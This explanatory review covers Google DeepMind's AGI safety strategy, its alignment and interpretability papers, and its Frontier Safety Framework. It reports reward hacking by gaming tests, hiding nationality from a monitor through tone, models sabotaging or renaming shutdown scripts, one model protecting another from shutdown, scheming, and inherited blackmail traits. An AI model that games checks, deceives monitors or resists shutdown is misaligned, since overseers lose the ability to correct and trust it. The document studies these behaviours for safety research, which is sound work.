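- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible. Safety measures should therefore fit into current methods of development and be ready at short notice.
- AI that automates research could speed up the development of further AI, leaving people little time to react. Safety researchers may then have to hand over some of their own work to AI.
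- AI's general abilities will not leap ahead without a large increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort. Developers can therefore test their approach and correct it as models improve.

The body of the paper adds a fifth assumption, that the current approach to building AI will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. The plan for misuse also assumes that dangerous abilities will arise in leading models from centralized developers. If someone could get the same abilities by combining several easily copied components, safeguards on any one component would not help much.

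Mowshowitz accepted most of this but found the fourth assumption frightening. He thought some earlier models, such as GPT-4, already looked like fairly abrupt jumps from the outside. More importantly, steady growth in ability can still change behaviour suddenly, once a model becomes just capable enough for a new strategy to work. For example, a model might have no use for deceiving its testers until it is good enough to succeed. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to plan mainly for gradual progress but wanted the lab to plan for a sudden jump too, including who could raise the alarm and what would happen next.

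### The reasons for leaving out mistakes and structural risks

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" leaves mistakes out on the grounds that they are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. Standard safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and, according to the paper, should work about as well for AI. Existing defences against deliberate attack should also stop errors. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so better AI should make fewer of them. For cases that need more assurance, the paper suggests keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, having a separate system check each action before it takes effect, and deploying AI in careful stages.

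This is a reasonable argument about probability, but it depends on people continuing to use the safety measures. The Uber car had an emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled it. The human record may also be a poor guide to AI, because thousands of copies of one model could share a blind spot and make the same mistake at once.

The paper describes two settings in which a severe mistake seems most plausible. An AI scientist might develop a dangerous technology without recognizing the danger, and better AI does not clearly solve this, because a more capable AI scientist also invents more. Armed forces might deploy AI despite the risks because they fear falling behind a rival. This second danger belongs partly to each of two risk areas that the paper leaves out, because the harm would be a mistake but the pressure behind it would be structural.

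*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* excludes structural risks, though it does not argue that severe harm from them is unlikely. It calls them a much bigger category and leaves them out because each risk often needs its own approach, and because solutions often require new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create alone. The second reason follows partly from the definition, since a harm that one developer could have prevented by changing its own system is not structural.

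Although a technical paper cannot solve these structural problems, the lab still contributes to them, because a large developer adds to the competitive pressure on others. The paper acknowledges that governance is at least as important as the technical work, and that if only one developer adds safeguards, an attacker can use another developer's less secure model. The success of its plan against misuse therefore depends partly on a structural problem that it leaves to others. Mowshowitz, who criticized much else in the paper, did not object to its leaving out mistakes and structural risks. He thought ordinary practices could deal with most mistakes and that Google was in no position to do the work of governments.

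People who give more weight to structural causes have objected to this kind of sorting for years. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) criticized the older, two-way split. He worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers only need to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Shah replied that "accident" can imply more blame than "structural". People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a "structural" problem sounds like one in which no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought that "structural" often described reality better. The 2025 scheme partly addresses his objection by giving structural risks their own category. But the paper offers no plan for them, beyond noting that better alignment methods would make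 solutions easier to implement.

### The two strategies

The plan for misuse has five steps:

1. **Threat modelling.** Researchers work out how an attacker could plausibly cause severe harm with an AI's help. They then set a threshold, the level of ability at which the AI would make this significantly easier than existing tools do.
2. **Capability tests.** Testers check whether a model is near the threshold. They cannot let an amateur try to build a biological weapon, so they use substitutes, such as a multiple-choice test on how to make a pathogen. They also have to bring out the model's full ability. On one cybersecurity benchmark, researchers improved a model's performance up to twentyfold with methods such as giving it tools and letting it reason step by step.
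3. **Mitigation.** If the model is too capable, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, restricts access to vetted users and protects its weights from theft. Developers can also use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly repairing software flaws in critical infrastructure.
4. **Red-teaming.** A separate group tries to break the safeguards. It gets extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how they work, because a real attacker might put in much more effort.
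5. **Safety case.** The developer sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to release. The argument may be that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that the safeguards are strong enough.

The Frontier Safety Framework puts this plan into practice. The lab does not expect any single safeguard to hold, so it plans to use several layers of defence. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may have only a shallow effect, and full resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible. Researchers have written over 9,000 papers in a decade on the related problem of protecting image-recognition systems from being fooled, without finding a general solution.

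The last step is the least developed. Red-teaming can show how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, but the paper says more research is needed to translate this into an overall level of risk. An outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise found that Google DeepMind gave no numerical confidence level or safety margin for its safety cases, and called for safety cases on misalignment too.

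The plan for misalignment is to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge work they could not evaluate alone, and to limit the damage a model could do if that training fails.

### Gaps and conflicts between the areas

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses similar headings (accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment) but reaches different conclusions. It argues that treating AI as a normal technology, and not as something humanlike, leads to fundamentally different measures, and it recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. This disagreement is a problem for a scheme that sorts harms by how to prevent them, because people who disagree about prevention may have no reason to use the same categories.

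Mowshowitz described the scheme as a taxonomy of fault, in which each area corresponds to someone to blame or, with structural risks, to nobody in particular. He thought it came close to covering everything if read broadly, but he found two gaps. The first is that a person might rely on an AI for more and more decisions and slowly lose the ability to run their own life, without any misuse, misalignment or identifiable mistake. The paper lists some harms to individuals under structural risks, such as AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, but its definition of structural risks requires several interacting parties and fits these cases poorly. The second gap is honest human error. A user may ask for something harmful without realizing it, and the AI may do exactly what the user wanted. The paper's category of mistakes leaves this out because it covers only what the AI fails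 to know.

Progress in one risk area may make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that some alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Alignment methods make AI more controllable, which makes it easier to use for a complicated crime. Training with human feedback, for instance, makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes it a better source of dangerous information. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests as well, but anyone who can train it further can cheaply undo this. Someone could also use the same methods to give a model harmful goals from the start.

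Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ran no experiments and call the matter necessarily speculative. They want alignment research to continue, but favour methods that reduce the danger from misaligned AI without giving anyone finer control over what it does. They see promise in making models behave reliably under attack and in AI control, which limits what a model can do even if its goals are bad. They also put particular weight on governance, because measures such as slowing a race between developers could reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse.

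The lab's plan already includes much of this, since monitoring and access limits are useful against both hostile users and hostile AI. The conflict is sharper over alignment research. Shah and colleagues write that techniques for aligning models to arbitrary targets would help governments regulate AI, because regulators could then require models to follow even loosely worded rules. A repressive government could use the same techniques to make models serve its own ends.

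If a company's leaders, or a government that controlled them, used an obedient AI to seize power, the case might not fit any of the four areas. The paper defines misuse as going against the developer's intent. Here the AI would be doing what its developer wanted, so it would be neither misused nor misaligned in the paper's sense. The paper does note that AI may concentrate power in the hands of those who control it, and it proposes limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own. That would help against a rogue employee but would not stop the people who run the company.

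## Published research on misalignment

Google DeepMind's alignment researchers have worked on parts of the 2025 plan for misalignment and published papers that show how well their ideas have held up. These papers include plans and methods for monitoring AI agents and limiting what the agents can do. Their other work is mostly about how to train, supervise and understand models.

### Training without credit for later success

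Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model scores well by doing something its designers would not want, as when a cleaning robot hides a mess. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers usually correct it by changing the reward, but they have to notice the bad behaviour first.

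In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) asked whether training could prevent reward hacks that no overseer can detect. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps. In their simplest test, an agent on a grid earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the session when it sees the box go in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box and then collect the reward twice.

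Google DeepMind researchers developed a method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and all later rewards, so training encourages an early action that sets up a later cheat. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward plus an approval score. The score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The model can still learn long plans, but only those whose benefits the overseer can foresee.

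A programming experiment shows the difference. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash problems such as deciding whether a triangle with given sides is isosceles. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct answer. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered a good range of cases. In the second step, the model wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. The model could earn up to 0.1 for good tests and up to 1 for passing them, and it lost 0.002 for each character of code.

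The table applies those weights to two strategies, with invented pass rates and program lengths. It leaves out small rewards for formatting, which would be the same for both.

| | Varied tests and a real attempt at the problem | Ten isosceles triangles and a program that always answers "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for tests passed | 0.8 (8 of 10) | 1.0 (10 of 10) |
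| Deduction for length | 0.3 (150 characters) | 0.1 (50 characters) |
| Credit to the test-writing step, ordinary training | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit to the test-writing step, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training reinforces the useless tests because the model can then easily write a program that passes them. MONA removes this incentive. If the model writes varied tests, its program has to pass them.

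Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems, kept 500 others for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Ordinary training produced higher scores on the model's own tests but lower scores on a hidden set of good tests, while MONA did the reverse. The researchers had to tell the model that it was a "bad programmer", because Gemini was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, reports that in early versions of the experiment the model hardly ever cheated and both methods gave safe results. The experiment therefore shows what MONA does when a model is inclined to explore cheating, but not how often ordinary training leads to cheating.

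The second environment involved loan applications. The model first summarized an application and then made its decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances in reassuring terms and raised doubts about an English applicant with the same figures. The MONA model got about the best score possible without using nationality.

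In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model received a higher reward for mentioning nationality openly, but it still hid the information. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality in such decisions. If so, a model can learn to conceal its reasons even when nobody punishes it for stating them.

MONA does not prevent single-step cheats, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns memorized answers. It also rules out good strategies that people cannot understand. For example, an overseer would probably not have approved AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder at first. The protection also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model completed the task, the hidden use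 of nationality came back. They also tried an auction environment, expecting ordinary training to make agents collude, but the agents never settled into collusion, so the result was inconclusive.

Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for AI systems much more capable than today's, because people might not be able to detect cheating by such systems. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

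### Helping people judge what they cannot check

MONA depends on an overseer who can tell a good plan from a bad one. Amplified oversight is meant to improve the overseer's judgment, and the lab's main proposal for this is debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the change and another looks for flaws. The second claims that a function returns the wrong value, the first traces through the function to defend it, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is installed. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

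A dishonest debater can defeat this process by breaking an easy question into many hard ones and hiding an error among them. The honest opponent may know that something is wrong but be unable to find it with any realistic amount of computing. Under the older rules, the opponent then loses because it has to pick the faulty part. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

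Brown-Cohen and colleagues shift the burden to the debater making the claim, the "prover". The prover breaks its claim into parts, and an "estimator" gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must choose one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If the prover has hidden an error so well that it can't find the error itself, it can't show which estimate is unreasonable, so the estimator wins. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

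These rules make it harder for an honest prover to win, because the estimator can defeat a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. The prover therefore needs a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion does not become much more or less likely when those probabilities change slightly. An argument with 100 independent steps that must all be true is unstable, because its conclusion has a 37% chance of being true if each step has a 99% chance, but a 90% chance if each step has a 99.9% chance. An argument that a program works can be stable if many overlapping tests support it, because no single test is decisive. The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover cannot find a stable argument for it.

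These mathematical guarantees apply to idealized debaters, and language models trained in this way might not behave as the proofs require. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into the main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) examines whether human raters can still add anything when an AI is better than they are at the task. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters recruited online.

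The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and Jain and colleagues treated agreement among its verdicts as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. Giving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with these difficult sentences. One group of raters worked alone, and nine other groups each saw a different selection of the AI's work. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the AI's own verdict, which these raters did not see, was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored about 86% when the AI was right but did significantly worse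 than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they gained nothing significant overall. Shah and colleagues had warned in the strategy paper that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation may simply defer to the AI, which defeats the purpose of having a person there.

One group of raters saw a simple form of debate, in which the AI argued for both verdicts. These raters did not overtrust the AI, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters. They may have ignored its arguments, since they had twice as much to read as any other group. The AI had also not been trained to argue both sides, so the result is only weak evidence against debate.

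In the best arrangement, people voted on the difficult sentences with the quotations in front of them, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%, with nearly 30% fewer errors than the AI made alone. This result may be inflated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, and some raters had practised in earlier rounds. Practice mattered a lot. In a later round, unaided raters reached 82.7% across all the sentences, quotations no longer helped with the difficult ones, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

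Under the 2025 paper's definitions, a false statement from a chatbot is often a mistake rather than misalignment. Jain and colleagues chose fact-checking partly because people already find it hard, so it is useful practice for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. An experiment on mistakes can therefore be intended to help with misalignment.

### Interpretability after sparse autoencoders

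The lab's interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are neural networks that re-express another model's internal activity using a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers hoped each unit would correspond to one concept, such as danger or profanity. But nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so it was hard to tell how well the method worked.

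In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested autoencoders on the practical task of recognizing prompts in which a user wants to cause harm, including those disguised with jailbreaks. The main alternative was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. They expected autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, since a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the data.

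Smith and colleagues trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples using Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier using a single autoencoder unit could not fit the training examples. Classifiers using about 20 units did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

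Autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting question marks. Fixing such flaws probably helped the linear probe too, making the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders. Smith and colleagues also became unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should be expected to beat the linear probe at this task, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts.

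One task on one model would not justify abandoning a method, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at uses that had looked promising, such as spotting poor data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that good early results kept disappearing once they looked for a strong method to compare against. The 2025 paper is not fully independent of the single-task study, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both.

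Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority but still use them to explore puzzling behaviour. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and would instead pick problems that matter for AGI safety and check its progress on measurable tasks. The team thought it had wasted time in 2024 by improving technical scores without knowing what score would make an autoencoder useful.

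The post's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it was good at recognizing when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signal associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones.

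One commenter on the post objected that a constant focus on impact steers researchers away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs by asking how they would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. The disagreement depends on whether people can make AI safe enough without a deep theory of how it thinks. If they cannot, the new approach may produce many useful tools without solving the main problem.

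The change also brought interpretability closer to work on misuse. Probes like those in the autoencoder study became part of Google's system for detecting misuse of Gemini, although the team that built them belongs to a group that mainly studies misalignment.

### A suspected case of self-preservation

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a task. OpenAI's o3 did this often and Gemini 2.5 Pro less often. If an AI resisted shutdown to protect itself, that would be a clear sign of misalignment.

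For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. When it received the third problem, a notice warned that its next request would shut the machine down. If the model complied by making that request, it could not finish its task. The team counted only an immediate next request as compliance, a stricter measure than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance. The team then changed the instructions, running 1,000 trials of each version.

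| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

The third version also included an instruction to keep making requests, because the model had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. With the same clear instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 trials.

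Gemini's written reasoning supported the simpler explanation. Whenever it failed to comply at once after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. It also often wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that the behaviour pointed to "accident risk" and was not strong evidence of misalignment, by which it meant a model pursuing its own agenda. This conclusion moves the case from the misalignment category of the 2025 strategy paper to its mistakes category.

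That conclusion depends on the definition of misalignment. The strategy paper's fuller test is whether the reason for harmful behaviour lies within the model and whether the designers would endorse the behaviour. Here the reason lay within the model and appeared in its written output. In some of the trials where Gemini had been clearly ordered to allow shutdown, it tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run, which few designers would endorse. No harm resulted, but the same behaviour in a real system could count as misalignment under the fuller test, even if the model had no drive to preserve itself.

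A commenter on the post made a related objection, arguing that the danger comes from goals rather than a survival instinct. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, the commenter argued, and Gemini seems to have followed that reasoning. Clear instructions can override it in one case, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the investigators replied that the model had reasoned only about its immediate task, and that the experiment gave no evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. Both accounts fit the results, but they differ over what will happen as developers train models on longer tasks, which this experiment could not test.

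Palisade did not accept ambiguity as the full explanation. Its later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and confirms that wording matters a great deal. But some models still resisted shutdown when given clearer prompts, and Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97% with one of them, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own experiment and found them less effective than the ones it had written. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of words, which is a reason for caution because users do not write prompts this carefully.

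Later evidence is mixed too. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goals. The team said businesses almost never use such language. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, whose prompts also omitted this language, saw Gemini 3 Flash disable a shutdown mechanism to protect another AI it had worked well with. An unclear order about the model's own shutdown does not obviously explain this behavior.

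Shah and Farquhar describe a similar problem in the team's own tests. Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it detected an evaluation, because it treated the exercise as a test of its strategic ability. Bad results like these can overstate misalignment, whereas Claude's good result understated it.

### Where Gemini's safety behaviour comes from

The Deep Alignment studies examine Gemini itself, which Google trains in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes later. Anyone who wants to make Gemini safer needs to know which stage matters most.

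In 2026 the interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and gave them SFT but no later training. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, it compared them with the models that Google had released, using four kinds of test:

- dilemmas in which a model could make a misaligned choice;
- harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful;
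- a programming task on which the model could cheat;
- 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's website for developers.

The two versions of each model behaved very similarly across the tests, which surprised the team. It concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene and planned to do so. The comparison supports only the claim that later training changes little on these measures. It cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, and the team credits the combination. Readers of *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* suggested instead that Google may be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, or that the tests may miss the traits that reinforcement learning changes. The team warned that the result might not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

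*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic material based on a short description of desirable traits. The researchers drew on earlier work suggesting that a model generalizes better if it learns the reasons for a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The part of the training that used chat examples instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike the examples.

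According to PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind Explores Why SFT Filters Fail for LLM Safety*, a model could pick up bad traits from the "teacher" model that supplied its training examples, even after the examples showing those traits were deleted. The traits included negative emotion, confusion about the date and even blackmail. The researchers proposed seven possible reasons, including subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from examples that do not visibly show it. A developer who trains one model on another's answers may therefore pass on flaws that no inspection of the data would reveal.

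### What the papers leave out

Published papers are a poor guide to how the alignment groups spend their time. According to Shah and Farquhar, most of the amplified oversight team's effort went into its unpublished experiments on debate. The team has published debate theory, the fact-checking study, in which debate was one of ten conditions, and MONA, which takes a different approach. Work on safeguards is also mostly missing from the published record, which therefore favours work that makes a self-contained paper over work that changes a product.

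Author lists are also an unreliable guide to the organization. Only two of the prover-estimator paper's six authors were at Google DeepMind. The interpretability team, not a separate Deep Alignment team, wrote the study of SFT. Members of the AGI safety team also advised more than 70 outside projects in two years, work that is not visible in a list of the lab's own papers.

Farquhar and colleagues built artificial environments to prepare for systems that did not yet exist, and advised against using their method on current ones. A year later, researchers were running experiments on the models that Google sells. This fits the team's own account of its move toward production. The papers are stronger evidence of that change than a statement of priorities, because the researchers had to do the work. The lab also published disappointing results, including those on autoencoders and auctions.

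Outsiders can check some of these findings much more easily than others. Palisade and Google DeepMind could test each other's explanations of shutdown resistance because both had access to the same models. Farquhar and colleagues released the code for their grid experiment but withheld details of how they trained Gemini, calling them proprietary. Repeating the SFT study requires versions of Gemini from before fine-tuning, which Google does not offer to the public.

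## The Frontier Safety Framework and the reports on Gemini models

Google publishes much of its work on dangerous capabilities as a set of rules, the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), and as test reports that apply the FSF to particular Gemini models. It has revised the FSF three times since May 2024. Google uses the test results to judge whether it may release a model.

### From a risk to a release decision

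Version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April 17, 2026 and covers four risk domains. Three of them concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The fourth combines misalignment with machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning a model's ability to do AI research itself. Every domain goes through the same steps:

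1. **Threat modelling.** Staff work out the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, and then the least it would have to be able to do for that to happen. This minimum is the critical capability level (CCL).
2. **Early-warning tests.** Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, staff test how close it is to each CCL. They also set an alert threshold slightly below the CCL, so that a model is less likely to pass the CCL unnoticed between two rounds of testing.
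3. **Response plan.** When a model crosses an alert threshold, experts judge how near it is to the CCL and Google prepares a response. This usually means adding safeguards. If the model still seems far from the CCL and the risk acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead.
4. **Safeguards.** Security measures protect the model's weights from theft and tampering. Deployment measures, such as refusal training, monitoring and account bans, limit the harm that users or the model itself can do.
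5. **Review and decision.** Staff test the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. If the model has reached a CCL, they also write a safety case. An internal body then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Google first runs quicker checks on later versions of a model. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the added capability could undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk.

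Google bases its security levels on those of RAND, a research organization. For the misuse CCLs it recommends "Security Level 2+", which aims to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A thief with such a model and enough computing power could soon have something far more dangerous. Google accepts that states might want to steal a model good at cyberattacks, but it argues that defenders could adapt and that stricter security would hold back innovation too much.

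The rules leave Google a lot of discretion. It can accept weaker security than it recommends if comparable models have no better protection, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It can also take into account that a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges part of this problem, writing that its security recommendations will work only if the whole industry follows them.

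### Cyberattacks as a worked example

A model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. No test measures that directly, so Google assesses how much AI could reduce the cost of an attack. This approach comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025).

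Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and self-spreading worms. They divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost, and staff estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

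The phases matter because they account for different shares of an attack's cost. Suppose reconnaissance makes up 40% of the cost and writing one particular program makes up 2%. A model that halves the cost of reconnaissance cuts the total by 20%, while one that halves the cost of writing the program cuts it by only 1%, however impressive the programming looks.

From these cases, staff identified four key skills: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. They worked with an outside company to create 50 challenges that test these skills in a practice environment. Twelve of the challenges are "hard", at the level of an experienced professional. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. This measure is cautious because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 53% chance of solving a challenge in 75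 attempts, but only about a 10% chance in ten.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. In two cases it found an unintended shortcut, but experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have succeeded without one, so Google counted both. The comparison is not exact because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than the 100 given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but could take more steps and had new tools, including web search.

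The result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. Google had expected the original challenges to become too easy for models and had prepared 13 harder ones with the same company. Each simulates a whole attack, with several stages that the model must complete in sequence. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google's experts concluded that it had not reached the CCL, and Google released it with safeguards against cyber misuse as a precaution.

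The gap between the two sets matters because a real attacker has to link the stages together. But a score of 0 out of 13 doesn't show whether the model failed at the first stage or the last. The CCL also concerns help given to people, and a skilled attacker might get past the one stage that stopped the model. Google called these results preliminary and did not report how far the model got. It also gave no score for the alert threshold or the CCL, so outsiders cannot work out how close the model was to the CCL. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' documents, the next version also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL.

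### Four versions in two years

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D |
| 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | A recommended security level for each CCL; a more consistent procedure for deployment safeguards; a section on deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | A CCL for harmful manipulation; cases in which a model might resist human control; narrower CCL definitions |
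| 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Tracked capability levels for less severe harm; misalignment and ML R&D combined; stronger security for the misuse CCLs |

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* offered "a spectrum of mitigation options" but did not firmly tie capabilities to responses. In August 2024, the safety team said that making this connection was one of its priorities. Six months later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 and said it had already built the framework into its procedures for models such as Gemini 2.0. Shah and Farquhar consider this revision particularly important because it made clearer which safeguards each level of capability calls for.

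Press coverage of version 3.0 focused mainly on the risks it added to the framework. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) led with manipulation and resistance to shutdown. The new CCL definitions received less notice but may have mattered more. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened them to identify the threats that most needed strict governance.

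Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on August 1, 2025, under version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. The company at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but decided after more analysis that it had not. Three months later, under version 3.0, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the lower alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark.

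Google said the new version fits real-world harm more closely because it considers the harm a model would probably add, not just what the model can do. That is a reasonable aim, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much use to a terrorist. But outsiders can't tell how much of the change in status came from better evidence and how much from the new definition. Google kept its CBRN safeguards, which limits the practical effect of the change.

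The tracked capability levels (TCLs) in version 3.1 cover harm that would be "significant" but not severe. Google handles them with a lighter version of the same process, in which a model that reaches a TCL needs an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case. Google DeepMind still listed 3.1 as the current version on its website in July 2026, and Google's report on a new model that October also used the term TCL.

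### Misalignment in a framework about capabilities

Shah and Farquhar write that version 2.0 made Google the first company to include a section on misalignment in a framework of this kind. They distinguish misalignment from autonomy and automated AI research, but accept that the three overlap. A model could be excellent at AI research without being inclined to deceive anyone. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* likewise lists deceptive alignment separately from misuse.

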